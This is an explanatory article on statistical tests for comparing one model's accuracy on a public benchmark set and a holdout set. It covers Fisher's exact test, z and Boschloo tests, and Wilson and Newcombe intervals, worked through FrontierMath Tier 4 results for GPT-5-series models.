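# Statistical Tests for Comparing Model Accuracy on a Benchmark and a Holdout Set

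## What is compared when one model takes two question sets

To check whether an AI model is as good as its test results suggest, researchers sometimes give it two sets of similar questions, one public and one it cannot have seen. Suppose the model answers 80% of the public questions correctly and 67% of the new ones. The drop may be due to chance, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have seen the public questions during training, perhaps with their answers. More than one of these can be true, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

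Contamination is common because most benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, are public, and developers train language models on text from the internet. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites contamination and faulty tests as reasons for abandoning a set of programming tasks that the company had published and that was widely used in the industry. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has opened a programme that tests models on data it keeps private.

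An *item* is one question of a test set, scored here as right or wrong, and a model's *accuracy* is the share of items it answers correctly. The *benchmark set* is the set whose score is in doubt, because it is public or because a developer has otherwise had access to it. OpenAI, for example, has had access to most of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The *holdout set* is a comparable set that could not have influenced the model. The *accuracy gap* is accuracy on the benchmark set minus accuracy on the holdout set, in percentage points. Here it is 80 − 67 = 13 points.

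*Contamination* is the exposure of a model to benchmark items, or close copies of them, during training. Researchers usually suspect it when they find a gap between benchmark and holdout accuracy, but a developer can also use a public benchmark to raise a model's score without training on it, for instance by choosing the design options that score best. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires that a holdout set have had no effect on any aspect of a model's development. A gap between the two sets can be evidence of either kind of influence, but it does not show which kind occurred.

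### Three kinds of holdout set

The standard holdout is a random split. The benchmark's builders shuffle the items, publish one part and keep the rest private. Since only the shuffle decides where an item goes, the two parts can differ in difficulty only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) split 1,000 tasks in which a model must find and use outside software tools, publishing 500 and reserving 500. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divided 20,000 multiple-choice questions in half and also balanced the halves for subject and difficulty. It compared model accuracy on the two halves before either was released, and for nearly every model the accuracies were within a point of each other. Given that baseline, a wider gap after release would probably mean that the public half had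 leaked into training data.

Authors disagree about how much to infer from such a gap. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions with a released part, a hidden part and a reserve in case the hidden part leaks, states that a new model scoring far ahead on the released part has seen it. Bandi and colleagues, whose gaps ran from −0.8 to +9.6 points, treat a large gap as a reason to investigate but not as evidence of contamination. Theirs is the better rule, because "far ahead" is undefined until someone has worked out how large a gap chance alone could produce. *GIM* (2026) reports little gap. Its ability estimates for 47 model configurations on public and private items have a correlation of about 0.97, and the points lie close to the line where the two estimates are equal. The second result is more telling, because a boost shared by all the models would leave the correlation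 unchanged.

Most benchmark developers publish all their questions, which leaves none for a private split. The alternative is to write new questions that closely resemble the public ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They showed annotators three GSM8k problems estimated to take the same number of arithmetic steps and asked for new problems with that many steps. They then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8k. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, a difference well within the variation between people.

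Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that the two sets are "highly similar, but not identically distributed", and concede that the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. If the lookalike is a little harder than the original, adding items makes the estimated accuracy difference more precise but doesn't remove the part caused by difficulty. Haimes and colleagues reserve the name *retro-holdout* for a lookalike that has also passed statistical tests of its similarity to the original.

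Researchers can also generate variants of the original items by keeping a question's logic and changing its names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns 100 GSM8k questions into templates and fills in each one 50 times, as ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* describes. Variants stay very close to their originals in subject and structure, but the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, which widens the gap for a reason unrelated to exposure. A model that has memorised how to solve the original may also apply that method to the variant, in which case the gap understates how much exposure helped.

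### What a score estimates

An accuracy of 80% on 100 items describes only those items, but people usually want to know how often the model would be right on questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this precise by assuming that the items are random draws from a "super-population", a hypothetical, unlimited set of questions that the benchmark might have contained. The score then estimates the model's expected accuracy over that population.

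A model has two expected accuracies, one over the population of questions that the benchmark set represents and one over the population that the holdout set represents. After a random split, both sets represent the same population, so the two expected accuracies are equal without exposure. For a lookalike holdout set, that equality depends on the assumption that its writers matched the benchmark closely enough.

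A model's score has sampling error even when the model has answered every question in the set, because the error comes from the choice of questions. Another 100 questions from the same source would have included a few more or a few fewer that the model answers correctly, changing its score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always giving the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The number a model gets right would still vary with a standard deviation of 5 from one draw of 100 questions to another, so a lead of 2 is no reason to prefer the higher scorer.

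If only those exact questions matter, this error disappears. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is just to know the listed answers. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat the benchmark's questions as the entire population. Uncertainty enters because the researchers save money by asking only some of them. Once the model has answered every question, item sampling adds no uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) explains that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs.

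*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set of items *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all the items that might have been in the set *generalized accuracy*. The choice of target can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report* notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to allow for the selection of items.

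The fixed-set reading is of little use for comparing a benchmark set with a holdout set. Apart from variation in the answers, it treats the 13-point gap as exact, but only for the particular questions in the two sets, and the new ones may just happen to be harder. Inferring exposure from the gap requires considering what the gap would have been with other questions of the same kinds. The population reading assumes that benchmark questions are drawn at random from an unlimited stock, but in practice people write, collect and filter them. A random split requires weaker assumptions because the questions really were shuffled, and the shuffle introduces chance whether or not a larger stock of questions exists.

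### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let *p* be the model's expected accuracy. A single score then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of *n* independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the *standard error*, the standard deviation that the estimated accuracy would show over repetitions of the study:

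SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 100 and p = 0.8 this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = √0.0016 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The true *p* is unknown in practice, so the observed accuracy replaces it. If the 67% score also comes from 100 items, its standard error is 4.7 points. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy and is proportional to 1/√*n*. At 80% accuracy, it is 2 points with 400 items and 0.4 points with 10,000, the size of each half of MMLU-CF.

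A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated from its standard error. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so for 80% accuracy on 100 items it runs from 72.2% to 87.8%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true accuracy, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

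A significance test starts with a *null hypothesis* that there is no true difference, which here means that the model's expected accuracy is the same over both populations of questions. The *p-value* (unrelated to the accuracy *p*) is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, such as a gap of 13 points or more in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

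A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way. A small p-value is evidence that chance alone does not explain the gap in accuracy, but a harder holdout set can produce one as readily as contamination can. A large p-value does not show that there is no gap, because the sets may have had too few items to detect it.

The standard error combines two kinds of variation. *Item noise* comes from which questions are in the set. *Answer noise* comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs, which language models do because they normally choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026) points out that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Wang calls the two kinds data noise and prediction noise. Their variances add. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of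 answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, and the variance of a single score, 1/4, is the sum of 1/12 from the items and 1/6 from the answers. The formula above, applied to one answer per item, already covers both. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the answer noise but not the item noise.

### One model on two sets, two models on one set

Comparing one model's accuracy on a benchmark and a holdout set is easy to confuse with comparing two models on the same test, as a leaderboard does, but the two comparisons need different formulas.

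When one model takes two question sets, the sets usually contain different items, drawn independently, so the variance of the gap between the two scores is the sum of their variances. If the model scores 80% on one set of 100 items and 67% on another, the scores have standard errors of 4.0 and 4.7 points, and the gap has a standard error of √(4.0² + 4.7²) ≈ 6.2 points.

When two models take one set, they share the items. A question that defeats one model tends to defeat the other, and an easy set flatters both. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) likens this to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. The right procedure is a *paired comparison*, which uses the link between two results on the same or matched items. The analyst takes the difference between the models' scores on each item and computes the standard error from those differences. For models A and B, the variance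 of the difference on one item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance term is positive as long as the models broadly agree on which questions are hard. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a difference between two typical models near 50% accuracy at 6 points unpaired and 4 points paired. The smallest lead that reaches significance falls from 11 points to 8.

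When two models answer the same items, a test that treats their results as independent samples is usually conservative but less powerful than a paired test. One model's results on two unrelated sets can't be paired, because the benchmark items have no counterparts in the holdout set. If the holdout items are variants generated from known benchmark items, however, the model's results can be matched item by item.

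A table of gaps for many models mixes the two situations, because each model's two scores come from different items but all the models are scored on the same two sets. Bandi and colleagues found that only one of 20 models did better on the private half. If the shuffle happened to put easier tasks in the public half, it did so for all 20 models, so the other 19 gaps are far from independent evidence. The shared shuffle is a weaker explanation for why the gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones. Because each group has so few models, Bandi and colleagues treat that difference only as a pattern to investigate.

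## Fisher's exact test for right and wrong answers

When one model takes two sets of unrelated items, the comparison rests on four counts: right and wrong answers on the benchmark set, and right and wrong answers on the holdout set. For a model that scores 80% and 67% on sets of 100 items each, they are:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark set | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Holdout set | 67 | 33 | 100 |
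| Total | 147 | 53 | 200 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the 147 right answers at least this unevenly. It doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation, so it still works when a set has only 20 items. Researchers have applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, and to GSM-Symbolic.

The statistician Ronald Fisher illustrated the test in 1935 with a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables* (Yates, 1984) goes through his design. She tastes eight cups, knowing that four had the milk first, and has to pick out those four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, and only one is entirely correct, so a guesser has a 1 in 70 chance of a perfect result. Another 16 choices include exactly three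 of the right cups. The chance of getting at least three right by guessing is therefore 17/70, or 24%, so anything short of a perfect result would have been weak evidence that she could taste the difference.

### From fixed totals to a p-value

Let the benchmark set have n₁ items and the holdout set n₂, with N = n₁ + n₂, and suppose the model gets M items right in all. Items differ in difficulty, but if both sets are random draws from equally hard populations, every draw has the same chance *p* of producing a right answer. Any particular pattern of M right and N − M wrong answers then has probability

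pᴹ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ

whichever items are the right ones. All patterns with the same total are therefore equally likely, and the unknown *p* drops out of the problem. What remains is counting. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. There are C(N, M) patterns with M right answers, and C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, M − k) of them have exactly *k* of the right answers in the benchmark set, so

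P(k) = C(n₁, k) × C(n₂, M − k) / C(N, M)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. With the row and column totals fixed, *k* determines the other three counts, so each value of *k* corresponds to exactly one table.

A one-sided p-value for inflation is the sum of P(k) over the observed *k* and every larger *k*. It is legitimate only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the scores, since choosing afterwards roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm. A two-sided p-value also includes tables that are as extreme in the opposite direction, and statisticians disagree about which tables those are. By default, R and SAS add the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019, *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*). Yates prefers to double the one-sided value, and prints a 1946 letter in which Fisher defended the same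 rule.

The two rules agree when the sets are the same size. When the sizes differ, a small change in the counts can change the default p-value a lot. If a model gets 6 of 20 items right on one set and 1 of 20 on the other, both rules give p = 0.092. If one wrongly answered item moves from the first set to the second, the counts become 6 of 19 and 1 of 21, and the default p-value falls to 0.040 while doubling gives 0.067. Yates uses these counts to argue for doubling. The p-values below use the software default except where doubling is mentioned.

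### GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath

The 50 hardest problems in the first version of FrontierMath make up its Tier 4. Two are public samples, and Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, tests models on the other 48. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice, once in the web app and once through its own testing software. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across both, five of which were among the withheld 20.

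Here the 28 problems are the benchmark set and the 20 are the holdout set. Accuracy is 3/28, or 10.7%, on the first and 5/20, or 25%, on the second, a gap of −14.3 points. There are C(48, 8) = 377,348,994 ways to choose which eight problems the model solves. The number that put three in the benchmark set is C(28, 3) × C(20, 5) = 3,276 × 15,504 = 50,791,104, so the observed table has probability 0.135. The full distribution has only nine entries:

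| Solved of 28 | Solved of 20 | Probability | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.0058 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0388 | 0.053 |
| **3** | **5** | **0.1346** | **0.25** |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2629 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2969 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.1897 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0628 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.0082 | 0.014 |

The two-sided p-value for the observed table is 0.25, the sum of the four probabilities for counts 0 to 3 (0.180) and the two at the other end that are smaller than 0.1346 (0.071). Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, and the direction is the opposite of what inflation would cause. The one-sided p-value for inflation is 0.96.

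This result is only weak evidence against inflation, because the test could hardly have detected it. With eight problems solved in all, the only significant evidence of inflation would have been the result in the last row, with eight solved from OpenAI's 28 and none from the other 20. Seven against one, or 25% against 5%, gives a two-sided p of 0.12, and even the one-sided p is 0.07.

The count of eight is also slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the group found an error in its grading of one problem and credited GPT-5 Pro with solving it. If that brings the count to nine, p is 0.46 when the extra problem is one of OpenAI's 28 and 0.14 when it is in the holdout, and the conclusion is the same in both cases.

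Later OpenAI models solved more problems and did even better on the holdout set. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 exposed problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* correctly describes this as "no evidence of over-fitting". But the difference is significant in the opposite direction, with p = 0.027 on Fisher's test. Exposure to the 28 problems should not make a model worse at them, so either this was a fairly unusual chance result or the held-out problems are easier. If they are easier, that could hide a real benefit from exposure. GPT-5 Pro also did better on the holdout set, but this adds little evidence that the held-out problems are easier, because both models took the same 48 problems.

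GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% and 55%, or 7 of 28 against 11 of 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this difference is not statistically significant, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.068. The same model's gap did point towards inflation on the 290 easier private problems of Tiers 1–3. It solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 others, a difference with a p-value of roughly 0.2. The 53 problems are held out in a weaker sense, because OpenAI has the text of all 290 and lacks only the solutions to the 53. This arrangement dates from the original contract described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

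All these counts come from a flawed set of questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more in June 2026. An unsolvable or misgraded problem lowers accuracy in the set that contains it, and a few such problems can lower it considerably when one set has 20 items.

### Why the test is conservative

For scores of 80 out of 100 on one set and 67 out of 100 on the other, the probabilities in the smaller tail add up to 0.0270. The distribution is symmetric because the two sets are the same size, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.054, which is just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

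With the total still at 147 right answers, the next more uneven table is 81 against 66, a gap of 15 points, with a p-value of 0.024. An analyst who calls results significant at p < 0.05 needs a table at least that uneven. If there is no true difference and the model gets 147 right, the analyst therefore raises a false alarm 2.4% of the time, not 5%. The FrontierMath p-values are coarser still. Only three of the nine fall below 0.05, and the probabilities of those three rows add up to a false alarm rate of 1.4%.

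A test is *conservative* when its false positive rate, the share of studies without a true difference that it flags anyway, is below the chosen significance level. Yates reproduces calculations that Joseph Berkson published in 1978 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, averaged over all the totals that might occur. With a true accuracy of 80%, Fisher's test had a false positive rate of 1.5% for ten items per set and 3.5% for 100 items per set.

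"Exact" is therefore a slightly misleading name. Fay and Hunsberger count at least four meanings of the word in the statistical literature. They use it to mean that a test is *valid*, which requires that its false positive rate never exceed the stated level, though the rate may well be lower. An analyst can bring the rate up to exactly 5% by randomising the verdict in borderline cases, but then the result depends on chance as well as the data. In Fay and Hunsberger's example, which compares 1 success in 6 with 7 in 9, the randomised test gives a significant result 70.3% of the time. Two researchers with identical data would have about a 42% chance of reaching opposite verdicts.

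### The alternatives

The oldest rival is the *two-proportion z test*. It pools the two sets to estimate the single accuracy p̂ that the null hypothesis implies, and divides the gap by the standard error that follows:

z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In the example, p̂ is 147/200 = 0.735, the standard error is 6.24 points and z = 13/6.24 = 2.08. A standard normal variable is at least that far from zero 3.7% of the time, so the 13-point gap is significant under the z test but not under Fisher's test. The chi-squared test without a correction gives the same result as the z test because its statistic is z².

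In 1934 Yates proposed a *continuity correction* to chi-squared that moves the observed count half a unit towards its expected value. For two accuracies, this shrinks the gap by ½(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) before dividing by the standard error. In the example, the gap shrinks from 13 points to 12 and the p-value becomes 0.055, almost the same as Fisher's 0.054. The correction is a handy way to see how far Fisher's test and the uncorrected chi-squared test will differ.

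The *mid-p* value uses Fisher's distribution but counts only half the probability of the observed table, plus the full probability of every more extreme table. In the example, the tail probability falls from 0.0270 to 0.0196, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.039. A mid-p test's false positive rate can slightly exceed the nominal 5% for some true accuracies, so the test isn't strictly valid, but its average rate is closer to 5% than that of Fisher's test.

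*Barnard's test*, which George Barnard proposed in 1945, fixes the sizes of the two sets but lets the total number of right answers vary. For each value of the common accuracy *p*, the test sums the probabilities of every table, whatever its total, that is at least as extreme as the observed one. The largest sum is the p-value. Barnard's illustration was three successes out of three against none out of three. Under the null hypothesis this table has probability p³(1 − p)³, which is at most 1/64, whereas Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20.

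Barnard's method requires a rule for deciding which tables are more extreme. *Boschloo's test*, from 1970, ranks them by their Fisher p-values. If the observed table has a Fisher p-value of 0.054, Boschloo's p-value is the largest probability, over all values of *p*, of getting a table whose Fisher p-value is 0.054 or less. Since Fisher's test is valid, that probability can't be more than 0.054 and is usually less. Boschloo's test therefore detects every difference that Fisher's does and sometimes more, while still keeping the false positive rate at or below 5%. It takes longer to compute, but this no longer matters for most benchmarks.

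| Comparison | z test | Fisher | Fisher, doubled | Mid-p, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/100 v 67/100 | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5 Pro, 3/28 v 5/20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 5/28 v 10/20 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 7/28 v 11/20 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.043 |

### The dispute over the totals

The calculation in Fisher's test covers only tables with the observed total number of right answers, which statisticians call *conditioning* on that total. They have disagreed for more than 80 years about whether to hold the total fixed in this way. A researcher chooses how many items go in each set, but not how many the model gets right. If it gets 147 right, a repeat of the study would probably produce a different total.

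Opponents of conditioning want a 5% test to raise false alarms in about 5% of all the studies that might have happened, and by that standard Fisher's test wastes evidence. In Berkson's example of a drug trial, 30 of 35 patients recovered on a new treatment and 24 of 35 on the old one. The one-sided p-value was 0.044 by the z test and 0.077 by Fisher's, and Berkson thought a scientist might reasonably call the second result destructive. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* likewise describes unconditional tests such as Barnard's as less conservative and more powerful, and cites an estimate that conditioning can lose up to 26% of the information.

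Yates answers with a card game in which a player deals five cards from each of two shuffled packs and bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. If the packs were endless, the chance of winning would be 5.5%. But if a player learns how many of the ten cards are red, the chance becomes 10.3% for five red cards, 2.4% for six, and zero for nine. A player who uses this total will win money from one who sticks to 5.5%. Similarly, the total number of right answers determines how much evidence of a gap a pair of scores could have provided. If a model gets only 1 of 48 items right, its scores can't provide evidence of a gap, whichever set that item is in, and Yates sees no reason for such cases to affect the p-value of a model that got 18 right.

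This argument works only if the total number of successes contains no information about the difference. It does contain some, but very little. In the published discussion of Yates's paper, Barnard calculated that for his table of three out of three against none out of three, the split of the successes held almost 14 times as much information about the difference as their total did. By then he had long since disowned the 1945 test and sided with Fisher.

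Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, give what seems to be the best explanation of why the dispute persists. They plotted how well different possible values of the true difference fit the data, with and without conditioning, and found the curves nearly identical, so conditioning loses almost no evidence. But it greatly reduces the number of possible outcomes. With ten patients in each group there are 11 × 11 = 121 possible tables, but only seven of them have six successes in all. A p-value is a sum over possible tables, so with only seven it changes in large steps. For 1 success in 10 against 5 in 10, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.14, the mid-p value is 0.076 and the plain chi-squared value is 0.051. Choi, Blume and Dupont conclude that p-values are a poor measure of evidence here and prefer to report likelihood ratios,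 which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

Unconditional tests also have problems with discreteness. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one such test finds a significant difference between 5 successes out of 9 and 7 out of 7 (p = 0.0496). Adding one more success to the second group, making it 8 out of 8, raises the p-value to 0.051, even though the new observation strengthens the evidence for a difference.

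The case for using Fisher's test on model scores is very strong when the holdout set comes from a random split. Suppose the model would give the same answers whether or not an item had been published. Then the total number of right answers is fixed before the split, which only decides which part each one lands in. The size of each part is fixed too, so the hypergeometric distribution describes the split itself. Yates makes the same point about randomised trials, and even Oscar Kempthorne, a critic of Fisher's wider argument, accepted the exact test there. A lookalike set such as GSM1k doesn't come from a random split, so the two sets are separate samples. Boschloo's test is then a reasonable choice for an analyst who wants a guaranteed false positive rate and more power than Fisher's test provides.

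Fay and Hunsberger recommend the conditional test for speed, an unconditional test with outcomes ranked by Fisher mid-p values for more power, and the plain mid-p value where a strict guarantee isn't vital.

### When the choice matters

The choice of test usually doesn't change the verdict, as the size of the continuity correction illustrates. The correction takes 1 point off the gap with 100 items in each set, but only 0.01 points with the 10,000 in each half of MMLU-CF. For FrontierMath Tier 4, it takes off 4.3 points. The choice can change the verdict when the sets are small and the p-value is near 0.05, as it is for GPT-5.4 Pro, where the difference is significant under the z test but not under Fisher's test.

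The z test is least reliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, because the normal approximation is inaccurate when some counts are small. Fisher's old rule of thumb was that every cell should have an expected count of at least five, and Yates considered even that doubtful for two-by-two tables. Of GPT-5 Pro's eight solutions, the expected number in the holdout set is 3.3, so the z test is a poor choice there.

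An analyst should choose the test before seeing the scores, since trying all four and reporting the smallest p-value would defeat the purpose of any of them. Yates also recommends printing the p-value itself. From "p = 0.054 by Fisher's exact test", a reader can see that the result only just missed an arbitrary threshold, which "not significant" would hide.

### What the counts must satisfy

All these tests assume the items are independent. If ten holdout questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, and the test will count one mistake as ten. The 50 variants that GSM-Symbolic makes from each template raise the same problem.

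Each item must also appear in the table only once. GPT-5 Pro attempted each of the 48 problems twice, but entering all 96 answers would have been wrong because two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Counting a problem as solved if either attempt solved it gives one result per problem. The two accuracies then describe the model's performance with two attempts, which is higher than with one.

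Finally, both sets must be scored the same way. Allowing two attempts on benchmark items but only one on holdout items would itself create a gap. Technical failures can create less obvious differences. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 problems kept failing because of errors in the connection to the model, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. This does not distort the comparison if such failures are equally common in both sets. If all three were among the 20 withheld problems, however, they could lower the holdout accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and using Barnard's or Boschloo's test instead of Fisher's would not correct the error.

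## Confidence intervals and bands for an accuracy gap

A confidence interval for the accuracy gap gives more information than a p-value because it shows which gaps remain plausible. Fisher's test gave p = 0.25 for GPT-5 Pro, which solved 3 of 28 exposed FrontierMath problems and 5 of 20 withheld ones. A model that scored 80.00% on 10,000 exposed questions and 79.34% on 10,000 withheld ones would also get p = 0.25. Neither result is significant, but the 95% interval for the gap (exposed minus withheld) runs from about −37 to +7 points on FrontierMath and from −0.5 to +1.8 points with the large sets. Inflation of up to 7 points therefore remains plausible on FrontierMath, where the model solved only a sixth of the problems, compared with up to 1.8 points with the large sets.

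A value of the gap is plausible here if a matching test at the 5% level would not reject it, and a 95% interval contains all such values. Checking whether the interval contains zero is equivalent to the usual significance test, and checking any other value tests whether the gap equals that value.

This matters most to someone who wants to show that a score is *not* inflated, which a large p-value can't do. Medical researchers have the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. *Analysis of two Binomial Proportions in Non-inferiority Confirmatory Trials* (2022) compares several of the intervals below for that purpose. An evaluator who considers inflation of less than 5 points harmless can check whether the upper limit for the gap is below 5. It is for the model with 10,000 questions per set,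 but not for GPT-5 Pro. Arawjo (2026) also favors intervals over significance tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, partly because people often misread the tests.

A confidence interval for the accuracy gap accounts only for chance variation. If the holdout questions are 3 points harder than the benchmark questions, the interval is centred 3 points too high on average.

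### Intervals for one accuracy

Most intervals for a gap build on an interval for a single accuracy. Statisticians call the one introduced earlier the *Wald interval*. With p̂ for the observed accuracy, *n* for the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, p̂. If a model gets every item right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss a question of that kind.

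Edwin Wilson's interval, published in 1927, leaves the unknown true accuracy *p* in the standard error. It contains every *p* for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, which means every *p* that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its solution is the *Wilson interval*:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval's centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed accuracy, and both limits always lie between 0% and 100%. For a perfect score, the inequality reduces to p ≥ n/(n + z²). If all 41 items are right, the lower limit is 41/44.84, or 91.4%.

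The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. If the model gets *k* items right, the lower limit is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting *k* or more right, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting *k* or fewer right. For a perfect score on 41 items, the lower limit solves p⁴¹ = 0.025, which again gives 91.4%.

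| Right answers | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 72.2–87.8% | 71.1–86.7% | 70.8–87.3% |
| 40 of 41 | 92.8–102.3% | 87.4–99.6% | 87.1–99.9% |
| 41 of 41 | 100–100% | 91.4–100% | 91.4–100% |
| 180 of 180 | 100–100% | 97.9–100% | 98.0–100% |

The Wald interval for 40 of 41 extends past 100%. With 41 items this happens for any imperfect score above 91.4%.

Scores this close to 0% or 100% are common in current evaluations. The last row comes from *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in Markdown text, which uses a perfect pass rate on 180 prompts to explain why it reports Wilson intervals. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, reports an upper limit of 5.6% where a model made no errors of a given type in 65 responses. With zero errors in *n* items, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3.8/*n*,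 or a little less when *n* is small.

A confidence interval accounts only for what varied in the study. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) used a single scenario and warns that its intervals do not support conclusions about others. Models often showed a particular behaviour in all 30 responses under one condition, which gives a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. That range reflects random variation in the models' answers, but not the choice of scenario.

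Statisticians usually judge a type of interval by its *coverage*, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the coverage of 95% intervals for a range of sample sizes and accuracies. Wald coverage was consistently below 95%, and was lowest with few items and high accuracy. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest value was 89%, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%. Clopper-Pearson coverage was almost always above 95%.

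Statisticians disagree about whether that last result is good. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) cites some who call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and others who prefer it when coverage must never fall below the stated level. The same disagreement exists over Fisher's test, and in both cases the practical difference is often small. A post in ICLR Blogposts computed both intervals for 25 models on 100 GSM8k questions. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were slightly wider, but using them would not have changed the post's conclusions.

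### Intervals for the gap

For one model on two unrelated sets, the variances add. The Wald interval for the gap is therefore

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) ± z√(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂)

where 1 denotes the benchmark set and 2 the holdout set.

In 1998 Robert Newcombe proposed a hybrid of two Wilson intervals. Let the Wilson limits be l₁ and u₁ for the benchmark accuracy and l₂ and u₂ for the holdout accuracy. The limits for the gap are then

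Lower = p̂₁ − p̂₂ − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

Upper = p̂₁ − p̂₂ + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The gap is smaller than estimated when the true benchmark accuracy is below its estimate and the true holdout accuracy is above its estimate, so the lower limit uses l₁ and u₂. The upper limit uses u₁ and l₂. Squaring the two distances before adding them corresponds to adding variances.

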